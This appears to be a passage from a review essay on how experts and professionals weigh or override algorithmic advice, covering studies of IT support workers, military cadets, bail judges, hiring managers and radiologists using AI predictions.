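More training doesn't necessarily make someone a better forecaster. In *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings* (Yates, McDaniel and Brown, 1991), undergraduates on finance courses forecast changes in share prices and company earnings more accurately than graduate students did. For prices, the students would have done better if they had assigned equal probability to every range of possible changes.

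Professionals also neglect useful aids at work. Sieck and Arkes describe physicians in one emergency room who used a simple equation to identify acute heart disease during a study. Once the equation became optional, they used it for only 2.8% of patients. In another study, only 2 of 91 auditors consistently used a formula for rating bonds. Neither case included a lay comparison group, so these figures do not show that experts resist aids more than other people do. Professionals can also leave an aid unused because it takes extra effort, or because they feel that making the judgment is their job.

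In *Predicting Civil Jury Verdicts*, Jacobson, Dobbs-Marsh and colleagues (2011) had pairs of law students and pairs of experienced attorneys estimate actual verdicts. Seeing a partner's estimates made both groups more accurate, but both gave those estimates too little weight. Logg and colleagues report that the attorneys gave them less weight than the students did. This fits the national security result, in which the professionals resisted advice whatever its source.

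### Experience on the job

If experts' resistance to advice grew steadily with experience, the longest-serving workers should reject the most good advice. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury (2022) studied 154 information technology support workers at a large Indian company, with up to 15 years of experience. The workers resolved requests for technical help with and without a machine-learning tool. The tool read each request and listed likely solutions from about 7,000 sets of instructions, and its first suggestion was right about 90% of the time. Once a worker chose a solution, the tool carried it out.

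Each worker received four tickets to resolve by hand and, in most cases, nearly identical versions of the same four to resolve with the tool. Workers with moderate experience resolved significantly more tickets with the tool than without it. The most experienced did about equally well either way, and the least experienced did worse with the tool.

The least and most experienced workers often turned down correct suggestions, usually by "releasing" the ticket for someone to handle manually later. Allen and Choudhury argue that the two groups had different reasons. Less experienced workers tended to release harder tickets, which took their peers about nine minutes longer to resolve than the ones they attempted. Highly experienced workers released tickets that were no harder than the ones they attempted. In interviews, less experienced workers said they had not known what to do with some tickets.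 Experienced workers thought they understood the connections between the company's systems better than the tool did.

Among the tickets that workers did attempt with the tool, those with more experience resolved a larger share. Their knowledge was useful once they engaged with the tool's suggestions, but they released many tickets before it could help. (This comparison is exploratory, because workers chose which tickets to attempt.)

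The interviews suggest that senior workers were motivated by fear of blame as well as overconfidence. They worried that a wrong set of instructions could bring down an important server and that they would have to answer for it. The experiment counted only resolved tickets, so a damaging mistake and a cautious release counted equally as failures. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, releasing a typical ticket makes sense if a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good. Nobody told the workers how accurate the tool was, which gave them another reason for caution.

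Allen and Choudhury could not assign experience at random, and each grade of staff received its own set of tickets. The pattern was the same within the middle grade alone, so differences between the tickets are a less likely explanation. But the experiment did not test how staff responded when a colleague suggested the solutions, so "aversion" here can only mean rejecting good suggestions, for whatever reason. Experience is not a reliable guide to skill at overriding, since it did not predict which bail judges overruled a risk score well.

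### Cadets and security students

*Algorithm appreciation* tested experts on advice that was meant to be good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also tested how well people resist bad advice. The researchers asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify a series of aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. After a first answer, participants usually saw a recommendation attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

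The cadets were better than the public at resisting bad advice. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice. Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, but nearly twice as often when they read that the source had been extensively tested than when they read that testing was still under way. This difference in testing had almost no effect on the public. The cadets seem to have responded to evidence of quality, which people need to do to use advice well.

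Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures are hard to interpret because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals (516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public) are close to the number of easier rounds in which any AI advice appeared (about 524 and 1,560, based on the design). If rounds with agreement were included, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

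The experiment is also a poor test of harmful overrides, because the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right. With two possible answers, the advice was right about half the time, no better than a coin toss. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so they were right to stick with their own answers. Doing the same with a system that was right 95% of the time would lead to more errors than following its advice.

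Military training may not explain the difference between the groups. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many more people had used AI. The cadets were also students, not experienced officers. Professional training doesn't always protect people from bad advice either, since physicians have followed wrong AI recommendations in experiments.

Cadets were more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than humans. Among cadets, disagreement exceeded agreement by about 7 percentage points, while among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by about 27 points. But this is an opinion about AI and people in general, and a cadet could hold it without thinking she is more accurate than a particular system. Attitudes can also be a poor guide to behavior. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) found that when an AI explained its recommendations more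 fully, participants said they relied on it more, but their actual reliance did not increase. It also found that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms.

A small cybersecurity experiment found the opposite of the national security result. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) showed 57 master's students reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, each with a recommendation attributed to a human expert or an AI. Students disagreed more with recommendations attributed to an AI, but those with more security expertise tended to agree more with the recommendations. Expertise may have helped them recognize sound advice. However, the students were not working professionals, and agreeing with a finished report is easier than giving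 up one's own estimate.

### Where the claim about experts comes from

Allen and Choudhury write that algorithm aversion is "especially salient among experts," citing the baseball study and the national security experiment. Neither shows that experts reject advice because it comes from an algorithm. The baseball study measured knowledge with a quiz, which is very different from professional training, and offered everyone the same rule. The national security professionals were real experts, but they discounted advice from people as well as from algorithms.

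Allen and Choudhury acknowledge that the professionals discounted both kinds of advice, but they misreport Experiment 3. They write that participants were least confident in the algorithm, although participants were actually most confident in it. The error matters because it makes evidence that people trusted themselves look like evidence that they distrusted algorithms. Allen and Choudhury's own data also do not show resistance rising steadily with experience. The most experienced workers rejected good suggestions more often than those in the middle, but about as often as the least experienced.

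The evidence better supports the narrower claim that some experts give too little weight to advice from any source. It is still unclear whether overconfidence is the reason, because none of these findings on professionals comes from comparing how accurate they thought they and the system were with how accurate each actually was.

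## Bail judges and hiring managers who overrule a score

When a bail judge detains someone whom a risk score rated safe to release, nobody finds out whether the judge or the score was right. A person in jail can't miss a court date and has little chance to commit a new crime. Similarly, a firm never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because they see outcomes only for the people who were released or hired. The federal probation data largely didn't have this problem, because those people lived in the community whatever their supervision level, and police could rearrest any of them.

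Two teams of economists have measured overrides despite this problem, one in a bail court and the other at 15 firms. Both teams studied statistical scores, not modern AI. The bail tool adds up points for factors such as age, prior convictions and pending charges, and the job test turns answers to an online questionnaire into a color. Simple tools are still the norm in courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on criminal risk assessment and found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning, by Pennsylvania's parole board.

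### Why the release rate has to stay fixed

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. An algorithm gave them a score from 1 to 6 for each risk, along with a recommendation. It recommended detention only for people with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of defendants.

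The judges released 54% of those high-risk defendants anyway and detained 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode the tool in 18% of cases. A little over half of those overrides were detentions, so no one can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released.

Comparing misconduct among the people a judge released with misconduct among the people the tool would have released could favor a strict judge who predicts poorly, even if every outcome were known. Suppose that 100 defendants include 70 with low scores, 20 with medium scores and 10 with high scores. If released, 7 of the low scorers, 4 of the medium scorers and 4 of the high scorers would commit misconduct. The tool recommends releasing the 90 with low or medium scores, of whom 11 (12.2%) would commit misconduct. One judge releases only the 70 low scorers, and her rate is lower, at 10%,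 because she followed the tool's own ranking but jailed 20 more people.

Another judge also releases 70 people but chooses them herself, and 8 of them (11.4%) commit misconduct. Her predictions were worse than the tool's, because only 7 people would have committed misconduct if the tool had chosen the 70. Her rate is also below the tool's 12.2%, but only because she released fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. A judge who overrides the tool only to release more or fewer people will then match it exactly, so any difference comes from disagreement about who is risky.

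### How to estimate outcomes that nobody saw

The comparison still requires an estimate of what would have happened if people whom the judges detained had been released based on the tool's score. The court's rotating shifts help with this because they assign people arrested at about the same time and place to judges almost at random, so each judge sees much the same mix of defendants.

The first step is to take everyone with a score at or below some cutoff and compare how different judges treated them. Suppose that judges who released 80% of this group saw misconduct among 12% of those they released, and judges who released 90% saw 13%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. At that rate nobody would be missing from the data, so 14% is an estimate of the whole group's risk, and also of the misconduct rate if the tool had released exactly that group.

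Angelova and colleagues repeated this for cutoffs with release rates from just under 70% to 100%. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for the people the tool recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. The researchers then compared each judge's actual misconduct rate with the tool's estimated rate at the same release rate. Some judges had few cases, so the researchers adjusted for chance before estimating how many judges did better or worse than the tool.

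The result depends mostly on the near-random assignment. Without it, researchers could only assume the best or the worst about everyone in detention, and the share of judges doing worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The straight line matters much less, because some judges released nearly everyone in the lower-scoring groups. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the few remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

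### Most judges did worse than the score

The judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate that was, on average, 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%, or roughly 300 offenses a year. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than a rule that released the same share of people at random.

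The published version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) in the *Review of Economic Studies*, reports the same 90%/10% split and also finds that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The 2.4 points, the 69% and the other detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper.

The comparison with random release is much less certain than the comparison with the tool. Two standard errors either side of the estimate give a range from about 41% to 97% of judges, so the true share could be less than half. For the share doing worse than the tool, the equivalent range starts at about 78%.

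Misconduct among the people the judges released was 15.9%, higher than the estimated 14.7% for all defendants. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate, although the number of offenses would have risen because more people would have been free. With 83% of defendants released, these figures imply that the detained defendants would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9% if released. That estimate is very rough, but it suggests that the judges did a poor job of picking out risky people to detain.

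Money may be part of the reason. The study counts people as detained if they could not pay the bail the judge set, and the judges' written reports contained no information about defendants' finances. A judge may have expected a defendant to pay and go home, and so overridden the score unintentionally when the defendant could not pay. She would still have made a prediction error, but about the defendant's savings rather than about crime.

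The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, Courthouse News reports in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This claim is weaker but supports the general finding, and it does not conflict with the 90% figure because 20% is a minimum.

### What the better judges did differently

Luck alone does not explain why some judges overrode better than others. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after allowing for statistical noise. Restricting override rights to people with a good record makes sense for courts only if performance persists in this way.

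To look for causes, the researchers sorted the judges into two groups. They put a judge in the worse group if there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the tool, and put everyone else in the better group. The better group can therefore include judges who probably did worse than the tool, so it is not the same as the 10% who beat it. Still, the better group lowered misconduct by an average of 1.5 points relative to the tool, while the worse group raised it by 3.5.

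The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. They did not differ significantly in years of experience, gender, race, politics, law degrees or time as a prosecutor. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. This was the only significant result among the eight traits tested, and it only just passed the usual threshold. Even if none of the traits mattered, testing eight of them would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

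The stronger evidence concerns private information. For each group of judges, the researchers trained a model to predict release decisions from the same facts the tool used. Each model was in effect a version of its group that treated identical records identically. The two models performed almost equally well, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The judges in the better group outperformed their model, while those in the worse group underperformed theirs.

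This comes close to separating exceptions based on special facts from simple inconsistency, a distinction that Grove and Meehl found missing in 1996. When the better judges departed from their usual pattern, they tended to have a good reason. The other judges would have done better to apply their own pattern consistently, even without following the tool.

What the better judges knew is less clear. They usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Angelova and colleagues coded facts from these reports that the tool ignored, such as the defendant's address and any warnings from court staff. Compared with the better judges, the worse judges were tougher on people without a telephone number or with an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct very well. They were also more willing to release people with documented aggravating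 factors, which did predict it. But these differences explain only a small part of the gap between the groups, and almost none of the better group's advantage over the tool.

The better judges may also have changed what defendants did after release. At the same risk score, these judges were about 13 percentage points more likely than the worse group to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, but about 10 points less likely to set cash bail. If supervision and treatment prevented some misconduct, the better judges would seem better at predicting misconduct than they were. The study's main comparison treats each decision as a choice between release and detention, so it can't separate accurate prediction from the effects of release conditions.

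The groups also seem to have reacted differently after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case provided little information about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, judges in the worse group released 5.6 percentage points fewer people, while the better group's release rate barely changed. The difference between the groups is just short of statistical significance on a rough calculation, so it is only suggestive. The overall drop in releases was clearer, and it mainly affected people whom the tool recommended releasing. Misconduct among those released hardly changed, as one would expect if the extra detentions were unrelated to risk.

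In a survey of 28 of the judges, those in the better group put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race. These findings don't show how accurate the judges thought they or the tool were. Overreacting to a vivid case could come from overconfidence, but it could equally come from fear of bad publicity.

### Were the judges pursuing other aims?

Some judges may have overruled the tool to pursue another aim, such as individualized justice, which *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests. For example, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac of sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk scores. Those judges may have accepted that young people reoffend more often but still thought young people deserved less punishment.

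Bail is a better setting for measuring accuracy, because the law in this city gave judges only one aim. Judges might have pursued other aims anyway, so Angelova and colleagues tested several. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests or only violent ones, whereas judges who cared mainly about serious crime should have done better when only serious crime counted. When the researchers weighted each offense by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool.

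Concern for racial fairness does not explain the result either. The researchers compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. About a third of judges produced smaller gaps than the tool did, but they tended to be the judges who predicted misconduct more accurately. If judges had been giving up accuracy for fairness, those with smaller gaps should have been less accurate.

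To check whether judges were favoring particular kinds of people, the researchers also repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. A judge who was lenient to all young defendants, for instance, should have looked no worse than the tool among young defendants alone. But in every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

These tests cannot detect an aim that varies within the groups, such as sparing a parent who would lose custody of a child. Other work shows that bail judges respond to more than risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then went back to normal afterward, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic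 Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges who follow a recommendation are blamed less if something goes wrong.

A general fear of blame would mostly change how many people a judge detains, and comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate removes that effect. Only an unusual aim would make most judges' choices look random with respect to every kind of misconduct the researchers measured. Poor prediction is the simpler explanation for most of the shortfall. Any judges who did have other aims were still falling short of the task the law had set them.

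### A trial in which the score did worse

Results were less favorable for a similar tool in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,891 first arrests. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based score that came with a recommendation for either cash bail or release without it.

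Randomization also gets around selective labels. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Nobody knows that number, but it should be about the same in both halves of the trial. If the judge releases 55 of these people when she sees the score and 52 when she doesn't, showing her the score spared three people from unnecessary bail. That difference would still be three if the true total were 65 or 85. In the actual trial, showing the judge the score did not significantly change the accuracy of her decisions.

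No defendant's bail depended on the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how the score alone would have performed. Even so, following it would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, without a clear reduction in the number of people released and then arrested. The judge's own decisions were preferable if an unnecessary bail order was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. An open-weight language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

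This result doesn't contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city. The Wisconsin comparison used the tool's recommendations unchanged, and they were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool that ranks defendants perfectly by risk will still recommend too much bail if its cutoff is too strict. The trial therefore supports overriding that cutoff, but it doesn't show whether the judge was better than the tool at telling which defendants were riskier. Its results are also preliminary, covering about 40% of the enrolled cases.

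### Hiring managers who made exceptions

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015 working paper, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li asked a similar question about recruiters at 15 firms. The firms hired people for simple service work, comparable to data entry or answering calls. Turnover was a serious problem because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were spent in paid training.

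The firms gradually introduced an online test of skills, personality and fit for the job. It graded 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow (moderate) and 20% red (low). Managers saw the grade but could hire anyone. The researchers adjusted for differences between places and periods and found that workers hired after the test's introduction stayed about 25% longer than those hired before, so the test evidently gave managers useful information.

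A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, or a red applicant while passing over a yellow or green one. To compare managers fairly, Hoffman and colleagues divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and number of jobs. Suppose three greens, two yellows and one red apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. Hiring the yellow ahead of the other two greens counts as two exceptions. Hiring the red and one yellow would have produced seven, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is two-sevenths, or 29%. The average across all groups of applicants was 22%.

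Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When the exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher, stays were 6–7% shorter. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about 25% at a site with an average exception rate, but by about 9% at a site one standard deviation above average.

If managers made exceptions only when an interview had revealed something valuable, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. They hired worse ones, which suggests that many exceptions rested on poor information or on preferences unrelated to the job. Even an unprejudiced manager who picked yellow applicants at random would shorten the average stay, because yellows tend to leave sooner than greens.

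Because of selective labels, it is usually unknown how long passed-over applicants would have stayed in the job. But some of these applicants were hired from the same pool in a later month, so the researchers could measure how long they stayed. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the red applicant, and yellows passed over for a red applicant stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, although that estimate is imprecise.

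The managers might have been trying to hire people who worked faster, even if they left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues tested this with data on hourly output for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Managers with higher exception rates did not hire more productive workers. The best estimate was a small loss of 0.11 tasks an hour, compared with an average of 8.4, and the data ruled out a gain of more than about 0.08. Exceptions therefore gave the firms shorter stays without faster work, which is hard to explain as a sensible trade-off.

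However, the study cannot distinguish mistakes from favoritism, because a manager who misreads interviews and one who prefers people with similar interests would look the same in the data. Hoffman and colleagues mention overconfidence as one possible mistake. They cite psychological research in which interviewers overrated their ability to read candidates, but they did not measure the managers' confidence.

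The evidence is also weaker than in the bail study, partly because the researchers saw who was hired but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turned down the job and the manager hired a yellow one, the data recorded an exception the manager had not chosen to make. Unattractive workplaces might get many such refusals and also lose workers quickly, which would create a false link between exceptions and short stays. The link remained when the researchers compared managers at the same site, and when they looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. These checks reduce the problem but don't remove it, since several green applicants can refuse in any pool.

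Applicants were not randomly assigned to managers, either. One manager may have seen weaker green-rated applicants than another, in ways the color grades did not record. The passed-over applicants who were eventually hired may also have been unusually keen on the job, although the researchers found no sign that those who waited longer were better workers.

More fundamentally, the hiring study compares managers with each other, while the bail study compares judges with the tool. The hiring study shows that managers who made many exceptions did worse than those who made few, but it doesn't estimate how many would have done better by hiring strictly in order of color. Some managers may well have been good at choosing exceptions, as the better judges were, but the study has no separate measure of skill that could identify them.

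This may be why frequent overrides predicted poor results in hiring but not in bail. Judges who overrode often were as likely to be in the better group as judges who rarely did. A firm that capped every manager's exceptions might improve its average hire but also block useful exceptions by the few managers who make them well. The recruiters also did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which exceptions had worked. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers who work alongside their hires, or who fill more complex jobs, may have better private information.

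## Radiologists who underweight AI predictions

The bail and hiring studies recorded what people decided after seeing a score, but not what the same people would have decided without it, so the studies could not measure how much weight people gave the score. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured this in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI image classifier.

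The X-rays came from 324 past patients in Stanford University's healthcare system. The researchers showed radiologists the images under four conditions: alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI's predictions used only the image, so the history gave radiologists information the AI didn't have.

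For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and, unless they ruled it out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of them saw each patient only once, but 68 read the same X-rays both with and without the AI, which shows how its predictions changed each radiologist's assessment of the same image.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests for only some patients, which is another form of the selective labels problem. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five chest specialists at another hospital to read all 324 cases, with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%, so accuracy in this study means agreement with the specialists.

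### An accurate AI that did not help on average

The main results concern two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. On these, the AI's area under the curve was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining a radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction raised it to 0.88, so the radiologists had some useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

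Seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate, though. The study measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' answer, which was 1 if the finding was present and 0 if it was absent. With the image alone, the average error was 0.226. Adding the AI's predictions raised it by 0.003, which was not statistically significant, while adding the clinical history lowered it by 0.009, or about 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions did influence the radiologists, narrowing the gap between those predictions and their own probabilities by about 18%.

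Some of these results depend on the specialists' standard. When the researchers used other participants' readings as the standard, the AI did better than only 43–48% of the radiologists. The benefit of clinical history nearly disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the image, or when the researchers recalibrated the radiologists' probabilities. The finding that the AI did not help was more robust, with the AI's effect on error ranging from a 3% reduction to a 9% increase across the alternative standards.

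The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 X-rays. It is old, so its ranking against radiologists is weak evidence about newer systems. The study's evidence on how people combine a prediction with their own reading is more useful, because that may change more slowly than the models do.

### When the predictions helped and when they did harm

On average, seeing the AI's predictions had almost no effect on radiologists' accuracy, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, and less accurate when the probability was near the middle of the scale. Predictions also improved accuracy when radiologists were unsure after reading the X-ray without AI, but reduced it when they had been confident that a finding was absent.

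Suppose a radiologist estimates a 5% chance that a finding is present, sees that the AI estimates 45%, and raises her own estimate to 15%. She has given the AI's advice a weight of only 0.25. If the specialists say the finding is absent, she would still have done better to ignore the advice, because her error tripled from 0.05 to 0.15.

Any one AI prediction can mislead a careful radiologist. But if the radiologists had reasoned perfectly, they would not have done worse on average across a whole range of predictions, so they must have been making some systematic mistake.

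### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues model the problem with odds, meaning the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Let H be the odds from the radiologist's own reading. Let L be the strength of the AI's evidence: how many times more often the AI makes such a prediction when the finding is present than when it is absent. In the model, her final odds follow this equation:

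log(final odds) = b × log(L) + d × log(H)

The weights b and d show how fully she uses each source. A radiologist who reasoned perfectly would set both to 1. She would also calculate L only among patients whose X-rays she had read the same way, because she and the AI use the same image and so H already includes part of the AI's evidence.

In this model, automation neglect means b is smaller than d. The other mistake is to calculate L across all patients, as if the AI's prediction were independent of the radiologist's reading. This is a general form of correlation neglect, which means counting shared evidence twice.

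To see which mistakes the radiologists made, the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict the specialists' answers from a radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions. They used its output as the benchmark for perfect reasoning. Then they tested which version of the equation came closest to the probabilities radiologists gave with the AI's help. The version with both mistakes fit best by a wide margin. In that version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own reading nearly full weight.

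Automation neglect alone would have wasted some of the AI's value without doing harm. Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives a finding a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by 16. The right answer is then 80%. If b is 0.26 and d is 1, she only doubles the odds and stops at 34%. She has moved the right way, but not far enough. If this changes her decision, perfect reasoning would have changed it too. If it doesn't, she is no worse off than she was without the AI. (The proof requires d to be exactly 1, and the estimate of 0.88 is fairly close.)

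Ignoring the overlap is more dangerous because it can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients, and a suspicious shadow on the X-ray leads her to put it at 40%. The AI puts it at 30%. If the AI usually gives a much higher figure to X-rays with such a shadow when the finding is real, 30% is reassuring, and she should lower her estimate. If she instead treats the AI as an independent second opinion, she takes 30% as evidence for the finding, because it is twice the usual rate, and raises her estimate to 46%, even with b as low as 0.26.

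The radiologists' answers fit this explanation. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their probabilities on average, whereas perfect reasoning would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what would happen to someone who ignored the overlap but otherwise reasoned perfectly:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in error with AI | Change with perfect reasoning |
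|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by their shares, the actual changes average about +0.002, which matches the AI's negligible overall effect.

Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would not necessarily help. A larger b would increase both the gains in the first group of readings and the mistakes in the last. The researchers offered some participants the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, and they seem to have moved further toward the AI's predictions without becoming more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that if the mistakes can't be corrected, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

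The study also leaves open the possibility that the radiologists reasoned well but misunderstood what the AI's numbers meant. In the largest group of participants, the AI's average prediction was about 31%, but the specialists found the two main conditions in about 15% of cases. If that average covers the same two conditions, the AI's probabilities were, on average, about twice as high as they should have been. Radiologists who took a prediction of 40% at face value would then have adjusted their estimates toward a number that was too high. The area under the curve would not show this, because it depends only on how the AI ranks patients.

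### Overconfidence explains part of the pattern at most

A radiologist could have a low b from overrating their own reading or from underrating the AI, and the researchers did not ask participants to estimate both their own accuracy and the AI's. Few participants had a low opinion of the AI in general. Their training materials showed that it had matched or beaten radiologists in earlier research, and only 16% thought it was inaccurate in a survey at the end.

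Overconfidence in the form of miscalibrated probabilities can be ruled out as the main cause. A radiologist who says 2% when the true rate is 10% is too sure that the finding is absent, and her probabilities would make any advice harder to evaluate. Agarwal and colleagues converted the radiologists' probabilities into the rates at which findings were actually present, then repeated the analysis. The AI's predictions still helped and harmed in the same kinds of cases.

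In the model, overconfidence could cause automation neglect, but the harm comes from ignoring the overlap, which doesn't require overconfidence.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) looked for a more direct link to confidence among the same 227 radiologists, using 15 findings instead of two. Martin defined confidence as the probability a radiologist assigned to her own yes-or-no answer, so a 10% chance that a finding was present counted as 90% confidence that it was absent.

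Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. A one-standard-deviation smaller gap between confidence and accuracy was associated with an extra gain of about 0.5 percentage points, roughly as large as the whole group's average gain (from 90.1% to 90.6%). This measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. When Martin tested overconfidence separately, more overconfident radiologists seemed to gain less, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

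The evidence is weak for other reasons too. The main result narrowly missed significance when every radiologist counted equally, and it is only a correlation. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because most of the 15 findings were rare, so someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored above 90%.

### Prostate scans checked against biopsies

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists in the United States and Europe to look for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. A biopsy or surgery had confirmed each patient's diagnosis, which is a firmer standard than expert opinion. The researchers had trained the AI, an image-analysis model, on 1,211 other cases. The radiologists gave yes-or-no answers, so their overrides can be counted.

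| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 75 scans | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second study, 100 scans | Not tested | 69.6% | 76.0% |

In the first study, each radiologist made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. They disagreed with the AI on about 23 of the 75 scans and changed their answer in only 20% of those cases. The AI's help made them more accurate, but they remained less accurate than the AI. This gap was statistically significant in the second study but not in the first.

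The reported averages imply that each radiologist overrode the AI on about 18 scans in the first study and was right on about 8 of them, with a catch rate of about 35% and a false-override rate of about 20%. In the second study, the rates were about 32% and 18%. The break-even accuracy was therefore about 63% or 64% in both studies, below the AI's actual accuracy. Overriding lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points in the first study and 6 in the second. The loss grew mainly because the AI was right more often on the second set of scans, while the radiologists were about as good at choosing what to override as before.

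A different aim probably doesn't explain the loss. Radiologists might reasonably accept more false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that such caution played a part. But in both studies, the AI alone missed slightly fewer cancers than the assisted radiologists and also raised fewer false alarms. (The difference in missed cancers was not statistically significant.)

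The second study also tested whether information about accuracy would reduce overrides. At least 30 days after the first study, each radiologist saw their earlier accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with the AI's help. They had to answer a question about these figures before continuing. They then saw the AI's answer at the start of each case, without first making their own diagnosis.

These figures should have reduced any overrides by radiologists who wrongly thought they were more accurate than the AI, but agreement with the AI rose only from 75.5% to 78.4%. When the radiologists overruled it, they were right 35.3% of the time. On the 50 scans used in both studies, their accuracy was 64.7% in the second study, compared with 65.7% with AI help in the first.

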